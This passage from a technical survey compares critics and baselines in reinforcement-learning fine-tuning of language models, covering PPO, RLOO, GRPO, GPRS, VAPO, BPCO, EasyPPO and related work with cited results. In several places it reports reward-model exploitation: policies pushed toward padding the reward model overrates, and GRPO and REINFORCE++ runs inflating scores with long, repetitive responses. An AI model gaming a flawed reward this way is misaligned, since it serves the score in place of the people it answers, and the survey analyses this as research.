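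The critic reduces the variance of individual updates around this sum, but it doesn't change the second term, which pushes the policy towards responses the reward model overrates. Larger batches don't remove that term either, because a frozen reward model gives the same response the same wrong score every time.

A critic trained on wrong scores learns their errors. Suppose the policy answers a prompt concisely half the time and with padding the other half. People would rate the concise answers 0.6 and the padded ones 0.4, but the reward model overrates padding and gives the concise answers 0.6 and the padded ones 0.8. A perfectly trained critic then predicts 0.7 for the prompt, so concise answers get an advantage of −0.1 and padded ones +0.1. With correct scores, the critic would predict 0.5 and both signs would be reversed.

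Reward models vary from one training run to the next. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for one short answer about who created Superman differed widely. Part of that spread may be harmless, because comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores on a prompt, so two models can give higher or lower scores overall and still rank every response the same way.

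Other errors are systematic, so averaging several reward models of the same kind will not remove them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs built from the same language model, data and loss. One adds a scoring layer to the model, and the other derives the score from the probability the model assigns to the response. The second design depended more on exact wording and was less robust to paraphrasing and translation of the responses.

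Annotator disagreement can reach the policy by two routes. If the labels train a reward model, the disagreement mostly shrinks the gaps between scores. Suppose 90% of people would prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 2.20. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them favour A, and the fitted gap falls to 1.52. A 10% flip rate is plausible for real data. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* that two earlier projects got their best results on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues when they assumed that 10% of labels were flipped.

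If the reward is a fresh verdict from a person or a randomly sampled judge, the same response can win one time and lose another. A critic can predict the chance of a favourable verdict but not the outcome of a particular one. This noise averages out over many responses, unlike the errors of a frozen reward model.

A correct automatic test produces neither kind of error, so the gradient noise measured on mathematics in the previous section comes only from sampling. Those measurements are relevant to the sampling noise in preference training, but not to the rest of the noise.

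### The constant that comparisons leave open

Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for one prompt and fit the preference data equally well. Subtracting the mean score of a group of responses to the same prompt cancels the constant exactly, because the mean contains it too. RLOO's leave-one-out mean does the same. A critic has to learn the constant for each prompt, and any part it hasn't learned stays in the advantage.

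Take two prompts whose responses are equally good but whose constants are 0 and 3, and a critic that has so far learned only the overall average score of 2.0:

| Constant | Scores | Minus the group mean | Minus the critic's 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | +0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −1.2, −1.6, −1.6, −1.6 |
| 3 | 3.8, 3.4, 3.4, 3.4 | +0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | +1.8, +1.4, +1.4, +1.4 |

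The mean squared advantage is 0.03 with the group mean and 2.28 with this critic, 76 times as large. The critic's updates are still right on average, because its error depends only on the prompt. But a single batch would lower the probability of all four responses to the first prompt and raise the probability of all four responses to the second.

This example is deliberately extreme. A reward model is one network applied to all prompts, so its constants probably depend on recognisable features such as topic or length, and a critic can learn that dependence. Starting the critic from a copy of the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, should help for the same reason. The difficulty is greatest for prompts unlike those the critic has seen.

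Checked rewards have no free constant, since 1 means a pass on every prompt. A critic for mathematics has to learn how hard each problem is for the current policy, but not an arbitrary constant as well. Good results with checked rewards may therefore overstate how well critics predict reward-model scores.

### The case that a strong starting model makes critics unnecessary

The best-known argument against critics in preference training is that sampling noise is too small to make them necessary. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that actor-critic methods were developed on tasks where the policy starts random. A language model enters reinforcement learning after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so at each step it puts most of its probability on a few tokens. They argued that destructively large and noisy updates are unlikely here, and that reducing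 variance further does not justify the bias introduced by bootstrapping.

They first tested this by varying $\lambda$ in PPO, using Llama-7B and the HH dialogues. They tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at 1, which involves no bootstrapping, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They also found that PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it did no harm.

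They then compared complete methods on the HH dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), using the same reward model for every method within a setting. GPT-4 judged the outputs against reference texts from the datasets or, for summaries, from the supervised model. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Method | What it subtracts | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
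| PPO | Critic, also used for bootstrapping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic as baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Running average of all rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | Reward of the other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | Mean reward of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The vanilla policy gradient beat PPO by 2.8 to 20.3 points. Both methods train a critic, so this gap is evidence against bootstrapping but only weak evidence about baselines. The REINFORCE results are stronger evidence against critics. A single running average that ignores the prompt did slightly better than a learned baseline in all three settings, by 0.3 to 3 points, so training a critic was not worthwhile in these experiments.

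RLOO's results, however, are hard to reconcile with the claim that variance hardly matters. RLOO differs from REINFORCE by using a prompt-specific baseline and sampling more responses per prompt. Both changes work mainly by lowering variance, and RLOO gained between 3.5 and 9.7 points. Some of that gain may come from cancelling the reward model's prompt-specific constants, which a running-average baseline leaves in. The experiments therefore support reducing variance with less compute more strongly than they support not reducing it.

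The argument from a strong starting policy also has a gap. A token that the policy was almost certain to choose contributes very little gradient, which reduces both the noise and the signal, and learning depends on the ratio between them. The very high ratio of noise to signal that Huang and colleagues estimated also came from a pretrained model, although that model was trained on mathematics with checked answers.

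Two features of the 2024 experiments limit how far they generalise. RLOO's responses averaged about 60 tokens on the HH dialogues with Llama. Gradient noise grows with length, so a result on replies this short is weak evidence about long reasoning or tasks with many steps. PPO's responses in the same setting averaged only 16.5 tokens. The policy had apparently converged on very short replies, and its 32.0% win rate may reflect that run more than what PPO with a critic can achieve.

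Ahmadian and colleagues also added independent random noise to the reward model's scores and compared RLOO with RAFT, a method that fine-tunes only on the best-scoring response to each prompt. RLOO's reward fell much less than RAFT's at the higher noise levels. Independent noise resembles the inconsistency of a judge that gives a fresh verdict each time. A frozen reward model repeats its errors, so the test does not show that RLOO is robust to them.

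### When rewards vary too little

Learning slows when the gradient estimate has high variance, and also when the rewards have low variance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses sampled from the policy for a given prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. If the scores barely differ, changing the probabilities of the responses barely changes the expected reward, so the objective is nearly flat.

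A choice between two responses shows the connection. If the policy picks the first with probability $p$ and the scores differ by $\Delta$, then with the log-odds of the first response as the only parameter,

$$\text{gradient} = p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \text{reward variance} = p(1-p)\,\Delta^2.$$

Cutting the score difference from 0.4 to 0.04 makes the gradient ten times smaller, even though the reward model still ranks the two responses correctly.

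For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}}\,\hat r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the policy at the start of training. If the average reward variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. The result holds for any measure of reward, including the true one that people care about. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so there is no sampling noise in it for a critic to remove.

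Reward variance and gradient noise are related, though. After a baseline subtracts each prompt's true value, the remaining mean squared advantage (0.09 in the earlier two-prompt example) equals the reward variance. This remaining noise comes from the differences between responses, which the policy also learns from. Subtracting a value keeps those differences, so it does not flatten the objective.

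The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and preference rewards, with a strong public reward model supplying the "true" reward in place of human judgement. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by compressing the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale and trained the policy with RLOO. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the increase in the true reward. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one deliberately built to be accurate but unhelpful, so they do not mean that accuracy usually hurts.

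The sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than models that ranked about a third of pairs wrongly. For the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. But high variance can also come from errors. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

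*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without rollouts, a separate reward model or a critic. The paper shows that the size of a prompt's gradient is at most a multiple of the cube root of its preference variance, which measures how much the predicted win probabilities vary across pairs of responses. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" draws nearly identical answers, so training on it changes the policy little. In one experiment with human labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave better results than training on the whole dataset.

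The baseline needs to be accurate on flat prompts, where responses score about the same. If every response to a prompt scores 3.5, the group mean gives each one an advantage of zero, but a critic that predicts 2.0 gives each one +1.5, which is noise. When the scores are nearly equal, GRPO divides by a small standard deviation, which enlarges the reward model's errors along with any real differences.

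### Reducing the noise that a critic leaves in

Better use of the labels can reduce errors before reinforcement learning starts. Ye and colleagues' variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) first trains an auxiliary preference model to predict which response would win a comparison. This model can be more flexible than Bradley-Terry and represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The auxiliary model then helps train the simpler main model, which may be a reward model or, with DPO, the policy itself.

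Let $\ell$ be the usual loss on a pair of responses $Y$ with human label $Z$, and let $p_\eta(u\mid X,Y)$ be the auxiliary model's probability for label $u$. The new loss is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_n\Big[\ell(X,Y,Z;\theta) - \sum_u p_\eta(u\mid X,Y)\,\ell(X,Y,u;\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{Y^*\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\sum_u p_\eta(u\mid X,Y^*)\,\ell(X,Y^*,u;\theta)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second subtracts the auxiliary model's predicted loss for the same pairs, and the third adds back its predicted loss for fresh pairs $Y^*$ from the reference policy. If that policy also generated the labelled pairs, the second and third terms cancel on average. This applies the principle of a baseline to the preference data instead of the policy gradient. Fresh pairs need no human labels, so the reference policy can generate as many as needed.

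For $n$ labelled comparisons, the theorem gives the difference in variance between the ordinary estimate $\hat\theta$ and the new one $\tilde\theta$ as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)-\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\theta) = \tfrac{1}{n}A^{-1}HA^{-1} + O\big(n^{-3/2}\big) + O\big(\|p_\eta-p^*\|_\infty^2/n\big).$$

$A$ describes the curvature of the loss, $H$ is a matrix that is never negative, and $p^*$ is the true preference probability. The first term is the gain, and the last term can cancel it if the auxiliary model is poor. The $n^{-3/2}$ remainder also grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.5. With billions of parameters and perhaps a hundred thousand comparisons, this remainder need not be small, so the theorem is more useful as an explanation of the mechanism than as a guarantee of the benefit.

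The gain comes from averaging over which pairs were labeled. Randomness in how people label a given pair remains in the first term of the loss. If the main model already describes preferences correctly, its expected gradient is zero on every pair, so the choice of pairs adds no variance and the theorem gives no gain. VRPO therefore helps most when a simple reward model cannot fit people's preferences.

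On the HH dialogues, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's responses to those of standard DPO in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. Against Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, VRPO won only 53% to 64%. VRPO used a different loss function from standard DPO, but it also won 81% to 84% of comparisons against DPO with that same loss, so the added terms probably account for the improvement. The gains were smaller on TL;DR, where the reference policy differed from the one that had written the labelled summaries. All of these runs used DPO-style training on preference data, without a critic.

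Another approach accepts that some scores are wrong and limits how far the policy moves on the least certain ones. Banerjee and colleagues estimate a variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ for each score and use it to weight the penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The variance-aware method penalizes raising a response's probability four times as heavily when the response's score has a variance of 4 as when it has a variance of 1. Under a simplified constraint, the variance-aware policy is provably no more likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the starting policy. The proof assumes independent Gaussian errors and does not require the policy's probabilities to sum to 1, so it motivates the method more than it guarantees anything about language models.

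For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, 80 policies were trained with ordinary PPO and 80 with the weighted penalty. For GPT-2, the variance came from disagreement among ten reward models. For two other language models, a judge model gave an interval wide enough to cover the likely disagreement among people. Across the seven combinations, the weighted penalty reduced the run-to-run variation in average reward by a factor of 2.5 to 9 without significantly changing the mean. The share of GPT-2 runs that ended below the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. In the weakest case, Mistral-7B with one of the judges, the share fell only from 48% to 41%.

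The "true" reward came from a second reward model or the midpoint of the judge's interval, so these results don't show that people would notice a difference. In the algorithm as written, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1 and the new weight can be much larger, so some of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty overall.

Group Preference Reward Shaping (GPRS) discards the part of the score that comparisons support least, which is its exact size. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, sample $K$ responses to a prompt and replace each score with the share of the group that it equals or beats:

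$$B(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat r(x,y)\ge \hat r(x,y_i)\big].$$

GPRS then subtracts the group's mean $B$. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the advantages, and one very wrong score distorts them less. Suppose the scores are 5.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the 5.0 is a large overestimate. GRPO gives advantages of +1.73, −0.53, −0.58 and −0.63, so it penalises the second response almost as much as the last. GPRS gives +0.375, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. If the first response is in fact bad, both methods still reward it most, because GPRS corrects the size of a score but not a wrong ranking.

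On TL;DR and HH, with two language models on each, GPRS's win rate against the supervised model was 7 to 11 points higher than GRPO's. Its lead over REINFORCE++, a critic-free method that normalises rewards across a batch, ranged from 0.4 to 8.7 points. GPRS was also more consistent across reward model sizes. In the training curves, GRPO and REINFORCE++ reached high scores partly by producing long, repetitive responses, which GPRS largely avoided.

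On mathematics with checked answers, GPRS and GRPO performed about the same, averaging 47.4% and 47.0%. That fits the explanation, since a checked answer has no inaccurate score size to discard. With binary verdicts, however, GPRS gives rare successes little weight, whereas a good critic gives them the largest advantages. Because ties count as wins, the gap in $B$ between an accepted and a rejected response equals the share of the group that was accepted, which is only 0.125 when one response in eight is accepted. Zhu and colleagues did not compare GPRS with PPO or any other method that trains a critic.

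## Why do critics fail in training, and how are they repaired?

Most critic failures come from how developers initialize and train the critic, not from the idea of subtracting a prediction. A critic may begin with wrong predictions for unfinished responses, learn from targets that contain almost none of the reward, or take most of its updates from a few noisy prompts. At $\lambda = 1$, such errors only make the policy's updates noisier, but at $\lambda = 0.95$, which PPO implementations often use, they also change what the policy learns on average. Researchers have proposed a repair for each failure, but nearly all the tests use checked rewards. The test closest to preference training uses a judge with a rubric.

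### A critic that knows only finished responses

InstructGPT's critic was initialized from a reward model, and this became common practice. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that this initialization can ruin training on long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ordinary PPO, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell.

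The automatic check covered only the final answer, so the pressure towards short responses had to come from the advantages. A reward model is trained to score a response at its last token. Its scores at earlier tokens are not trained and tend to be lower because the text is incomplete, so a critic initialized from it underrates unfinished responses. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by position and found that the earliest tokens had the largest upward bias.

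An error that is the same for every possible next token cancels out on average, so the damage probably comes from the choice between stopping and continuing. Suppose the expected reward is 0.2 whether the response stops now or later, but the critic predicts −0.5 for every unfinished response. Stopping now gets an advantage of 0.2 − (−0.5) = +0.7. If the response continues for another 100 tokens, the same difference of 0.7 appears 100 steps later, and $\lambda = 0.95$ shrinks it to 0.6%. Continuing therefore gets an advantage of only about +0.004, and the policy learns to stop. At $\lambda = 1$, both choices would get +0.7.

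Value pretraining repairs the critic by correcting its predictions before the policy starts to change. The program samples responses from the frozen starting policy and trains the critic to predict the observed return from every point in them. Yuan and colleagues saw the loss fall steeply at first, as the critic's predictions moved into the right range, and then slowly, as it learned which partial responses were promising. The slow phase seems to matter, because accuracy on AIME problems after 100 steps of reinforcement learning was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop at 150 to overfitting, although it could be ordinary variation between runs.

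*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, provides the cleanest test of value pretraining. It made seven changes to PPO, including value pretraining, and then removed them one at a time, using the same base model and mathematics problems with checked answers. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, and plain PPO scored 5. Without value pretraining, the score was 11 and the responses collapsed as they had under PPO.

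This effect is probably smaller in ordinary chat training, where replies are shorter and a KL penalty limits drift. Yuan and colleagues had set that penalty to zero. With preference rewards, pretraining a copied reward model on unfinished responses should remove most of the bias while preserving the copy's information about each prompt's score level.

### Targets that lose the reward

The same exponential decay can affect the critic's training targets. Many implementations compute the target by adding the critic's old prediction to the GAE advantage. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward makes up only 0.6% of the target 100 tokens before the end. Nearly all the rest comes from the critic's own predictions at later tokens, so the critic mostly learns to match those predictions.

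Yuan and colleagues therefore use two values of $\lambda$. The critic learns with $\lambda = 1$, so its target is the observed return, while the policy uses a lower value to reduce variance. In *VAPO*, using a single $\lambda$ for both lowered the AIME score from 60 to 33.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1, so the policy gained from some bootstrapping once its critic had learned from actual returns. Ahmadian and colleagues had instead found that $\lambda = 1$ worked best with preference rewards. They varied $\lambda$ in standard PPO on short replies, so some of the drop in performance at lower values may have come from a critic trained on poor targets.

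The paper on PPO's collapse includes a derivation meant to show that any value function can be used in the policy's advantage without adding bias. It removes only the subtracted baseline and leaves the critic's later predictions in the estimated return, so the usual bias remains when $\lambda$ is below 1.

A fixed $\lambda$ also treats short and long responses very differently. GAE relies mainly on the next $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, which is 20 tokens at $\lambda = 0.95$ whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. VAPO adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the response length $l$:

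$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the window is always 5% of the response, or 500 tokens in a 10,000-token response. Removing this change lowered the score from 60 to 45. The final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length, or about two billionths here, so the advantages of the opening tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic.

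VAPO's other four changes are to the policy's loss and the sampling of responses, and removing any one of them lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. Removing each of the three changes to the critic and its use lowered the score by 49, 27 and 15 points. These effects are not additive, because the changes depend on one another.

### Predictions outside the possible range

If the reward is always 0 or 1, its expected value must be between 0 and 1, but an ordinary critic can predict 1.4 because its last layer can output any number. At $\lambda = 1$, a correct response would then get an advantage of −0.4, and the update would make it less probable.

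In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) studied this and several other faults with a small controlled test. They selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve and trained the model on them for 1,500 iterations, using 1,024 responses per iteration. A sound method should bring the reward close to 100%. If a method falls short, the cause is the optimisation, not the model's ability or the reward. They changed one component at a time, kept each change, and tracked the score on AIME 2025 problems to detect overfitting.

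PPO's reward rose and then collapsed, even at $\lambda = 1$. Qi and colleagues first changed the policy update, replacing PPO with Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). PPO's 20% clipping limit is relative, so a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96. DPPO limits the absolute change in probability. With DPPO, training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ but became unstable again at 0.99, where critic errors enter the update more directly. Qi and colleagues kept $\lambda = 0.99$ as a stress test for their next changes.

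They then passed the critic's raw output $z$ through a function that cannot leave the reward range:

$$V(s_t) = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan z(s_t)\right).$$

The unbounded critic predicted values well outside the reward range, and its training was unstable. The bound keeps predictions within that range. For rewards between 0 and 1, it turns a raw output of 0 into a prediction of 0.5 and a raw output of 10 into 0.97. With the bound, the reward approached 1.

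The next change, training the critic on observed rewards instead of bootstrapped targets, made learning faster and steadier. It also showed that explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality, can be misleading. When measured against the bootstrapped target, it quickly approached 1 while the policy was still unstable. That target contains the critic's own predictions, so the critic can match it without predicting rewards well. Explained variance is informative only if it is measured against observed returns.

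Many PPO implementations also normalise advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. This amplifies noise near the end of training, when updates should be shrinking. For example, if the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the critic predicts 0.99, the advantage is +0.01 for a success and −0.99 for a failure, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Dividing by that makes every advantage about ten times larger. In the small test, removing normalisation reduced overfitting and left the training reward about the same.

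The last change was the length-dependent $\lambda$ from VAPO, with $\alpha = 0.4$. This gives the final reward a weight of about 8% in the first token's advantage. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.99, the model fitted the 1,460 problems fastest, but its AIME score peaked early and then fell. With $\lambda = 1$, the score did not fall this way, but learning was slower. The length-dependent $\lambda$ gave the best compromise.

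BPCO combines DPPO, bounded values, critic targets equal to the observed reward, raw advantages and a length-dependent $\lambda$, and samples one response per prompt. On about 40,300 mathematics problems, it beat two alternatives that also used DPPO: a critic method with separate and length-dependent lambdas but no bound or raw advantages, and GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The GRPO variant sampled 16 responses per prompt, with the same total number of responses. Removing the bound from BPCO slowed learning and lowered the AIME score, while restoring advantage normalisation made only a modest difference. On two models with 30 billion parameters, BPCO did better than the GRPO variant on one and about equally well on the other.

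### BPCO with a rubric judge

Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts. A frozen judge model of the same size scored each response against a rubric written for that prompt, and the policy saw the prompt but not the rubric. BPCO learned faster than both the group method and the older critic method. The group method eventually reached about the same reward. The older critic method finished slightly lower, and its critic had low explained variance.

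This result makes it more plausible that BPCO's changes help with preference-style rewards. But the experiment covered only one task, and the small judge that scored the responses also supplied the training reward, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the responses. The lasting gain over the group method was in speed, and the comparison matched the number of responses without counting the computation and memory that the critic needs. Qi and colleagues also didn't test removing any single component in this experiment, so the contribution of the bound alone is unknown.

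Bounding the critic's output is straightforward when the reward is a rubric grade or a binary verdict, but a reward-model score has no natural range. A developer could clip the scores, or convert them to ranks within a group as GPRS does, before setting the limits. A KL penalty inside the reward can also push the return outside the range of the scores. Putting the penalty in the policy's loss instead would avoid this.

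### Truncated responses and unequal noise

Training programs cut off responses that reach a length limit. Developers often exclude these responses from training because the score of an unfinished answer is a poor guide to its reasoning. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that excluding them from the critic's training as well is harmful.

Suppose half the responses to a prompt are truncated at the length limit and score 0, while the completed ones average 0.8. A critic trained on all of them predicts 0.4, so completed responses get an average advantage of +0.4 and the policy learns to finish. If the critic is trained only on completed responses, it predicts 0.8, so their average advantage is 0 and the policy isn't rewarded for finishing. When Zhou and colleagues excluded truncated responses from the training of both the policy and the critic in a coding task, the reward of completed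 responses rose, but the share of truncated ones approached 100%. Excluding them only from the policy's update worked better, although reward still dropped sharply once. The argument should also hold for preference rewards, since it doesn't depend on the source of the score.

Keeping every response leaves the critic with noisier data, and the noise differs between prompts. Write $h(s)$ for the features that enter the critic's last layer. For that layer, the expected squared size of the gradient is

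$$\|h(s)\|^2\Big[\big(V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the critic improves, but the second does not. If two prompts have scores with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.04, then once the critic accurately predicts each prompt's average score, their squared gradients are entirely noise, and the first prompt's is 100 times as large as the second's.

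EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its sampled returns, so that each prompt contributes equal noise. It sets a floor on the standard deviation so that prompts whose responses all score the same don't get unlimited weight. The best prediction is still the average return, because a positive weight on a prompt's loss does not move the minimum. EasyPPO also splits each batch into four critic updates. Gradient clipping scales down a whole update when its gradient is too large, so when each update contains fewer responses, an extreme one affects fewer others.

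Zhou and colleagues tested the weighting on coding problems with continuous scores. Without it, performance fell and then recovered when the critic took one update per batch, but did not recover when it took four. With it, both versions kept their gains. In repeated runs, EasyPPO collapsed in none of three, while a version that only kept truncated responses away from the policy collapsed in two of three. EasyPPO's best validation scores were 1.9 points above PPO's on coding, 1.5 on mathematics and 3.7 on a search task, with one run per method, but the larger benefit was that training did not collapse on any of these tasks.

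The coding scores came from automatic tests, but like reward-model scores, they are continuous and vary much more on some prompts than on others. The weighting should therefore be useful in preference training, especially on prompts where all responses score nearly the same, because these need an accurate baseline. However, estimating the standard deviation requires several responses per prompt (Zhou and colleagues used 16 or 32), and avoiding that requirement is one of the main reasons for having a critic.

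### A new output layer and missing long responses

A critic built from a pretrained language model needs a new output layer. In *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), this layer had only 2,048 parameters in a model of 35 billion, but accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient during the first ten critic updates.

Most of the gradient falls on the new layer because its weights $w$ are small and its input features $h$ are large. If the layer predicts $w^\top h$ with error $e$, the gradient for $w$ is $e\,h$, while the gradient passed back to the rest of the network is $e\,w$. Clipping then shrinks the whole gradient by one factor, including the much smaller part that would train the rest of the network.

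Shen and colleagues start the layer with very small random weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. Compared with a standard deviation of 0.01, this reduced the average loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45 and the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21. Weights of exactly zero, as in OpenAI's 2019 code, did about as well. Shen and colleagues also raise the clipping threshold from 1 to 10. This reduced the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5% but left the final loss the same, so the evidence for it is weak. Neither change depends on the type of reward.

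Pretraining data can also lack the kinds of responses the policy produces later in training. Only 5% of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% after 1,600 training steps. A critic pretrained only on the starting policy's responses can learn that long responses nearly always fail, which stops being true as the policy improves. Shen and colleagues pretrained a critic on responses from policies of different strengths. Its predictions were better early in training, and the policy learned faster and reached higher final performance. The two sets of pretraining data also differed in size, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

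With one response per prompt, the 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.9 on seven benchmarks when trained with S3AC and 70.4 with REINFORCE++, whose score declined after early gains. With groups of eight responses, S3AC reached 80.5 and an improved version of GRPO reached 76.4. S3AC also used its critic to select prompts of medium difficulty, but the group version still reached 79.0 without this selection. Each S3AC step took 27% to 40% longer than a GRPO step, and the researchers did not test how much results vary between training runs.

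All these rewards came from automatic verification. Preference training probably has a similar coverage problem, because policies often drift towards longer responses as they exploit a reward model. If a critic were pretrained only on the starting policy's responses, its pretraining data would include few of these longer ones.

### Warm-up and learning rates

A critic has to predict the returns of the current policy, which keeps changing. Developers therefore usually train the critic for a while before the first policy update and give it a higher learning rate than the policy afterwards. The most extreme ratio here is in *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), where the critic's learning rate was 30 times the policy's. *T1* trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, some with more than 300 tool calls. It sampled only one attempt per task, so the critic supplied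 the only baseline, with no group mean available.

| Source | Critic training before the first policy update | Critic's learning rate relative to the policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 100 steps worked best | 2 times |
| *VAPO* | 50 steps | 2 times |
| Qi and colleagues | None in the small test, 15 iterations in the main comparisons | 10 times in the small test |
| Zhou and colleagues | 30 steps | 2 times |
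| Shen and colleagues | Two passes over responses from several policies | 5 times, with two passes over each batch |
| Yang and colleagues | A warm start | 30 times |

None of the ablations described here varies the ratio on its own, so the table shows which ratios have worked, but not which is best. The VAPO ablation provides better support for warm-up, but Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from it in their small test.

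T1's share of solved tasks rose from 49.4% after supervised training to 64.0% after reinforcement learning. The reward was based on how many of a task's tests passed. An earlier campaign with a pass-or-fail reward never improved on the supervised model, so the more detailed reward may have mattered as much as the critic settings. This suggests that in preference training, a critic could learn more from graded scores than from binary ones, provided the grades are reliable.

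### The cost of a second large model

A critic as large as the policy needs its own weights, gradients and optimiser memory. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller critics on mathematics with checked answers. A single critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved policies of up to 8 billion, but by less than a full-sized critic did.

AsyPPO averages the predictions of two small critics. Averaging barely helped when both critics trained on the same data, because they also started from the same pretrained weights and so made nearly the same mistakes. AsyPPO therefore divides the responses to each prompt between them. Both critics still see every prompt, but they learn from different responses, which makes their average prediction more accurate.

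With this design, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics guided the training of a 14-billion-parameter policy. Peak memory was 20% lower than with PPO, and each training step was about 20 seconds shorter. Liu and colleagues report average gains over PPO of more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and about 3% for policies of 8 and 14 billion. The full method also ignores advantages at tokens where the two critics agree most closely. In one test that reused data heavily, this added about 6 points, so the overall gains do not measure the effect of small critics alone.

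InstructGPT's small critic is a precedent in preference training, but Ouyang and colleagues did not report what a larger one would have added.

### Information hidden from the policy

A critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy never receives. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calls a critic that does this a privileged value function. Its input might include the correct answer to a problem, the judge's rubric, or other responses to the same prompt with their rewards.

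As with any baseline, the average update stays the same if the extra information $z_t$ is independent of the next token given the text so far ($z_t \perp a_t \mid s_t$). A reference answer meets this condition because it exists before the policy writes anything, but a judge's comments on the finished response do not. This guarantee holds only at $\lambda = 1$, because bootstrapping reintroduces bias from critic errors.

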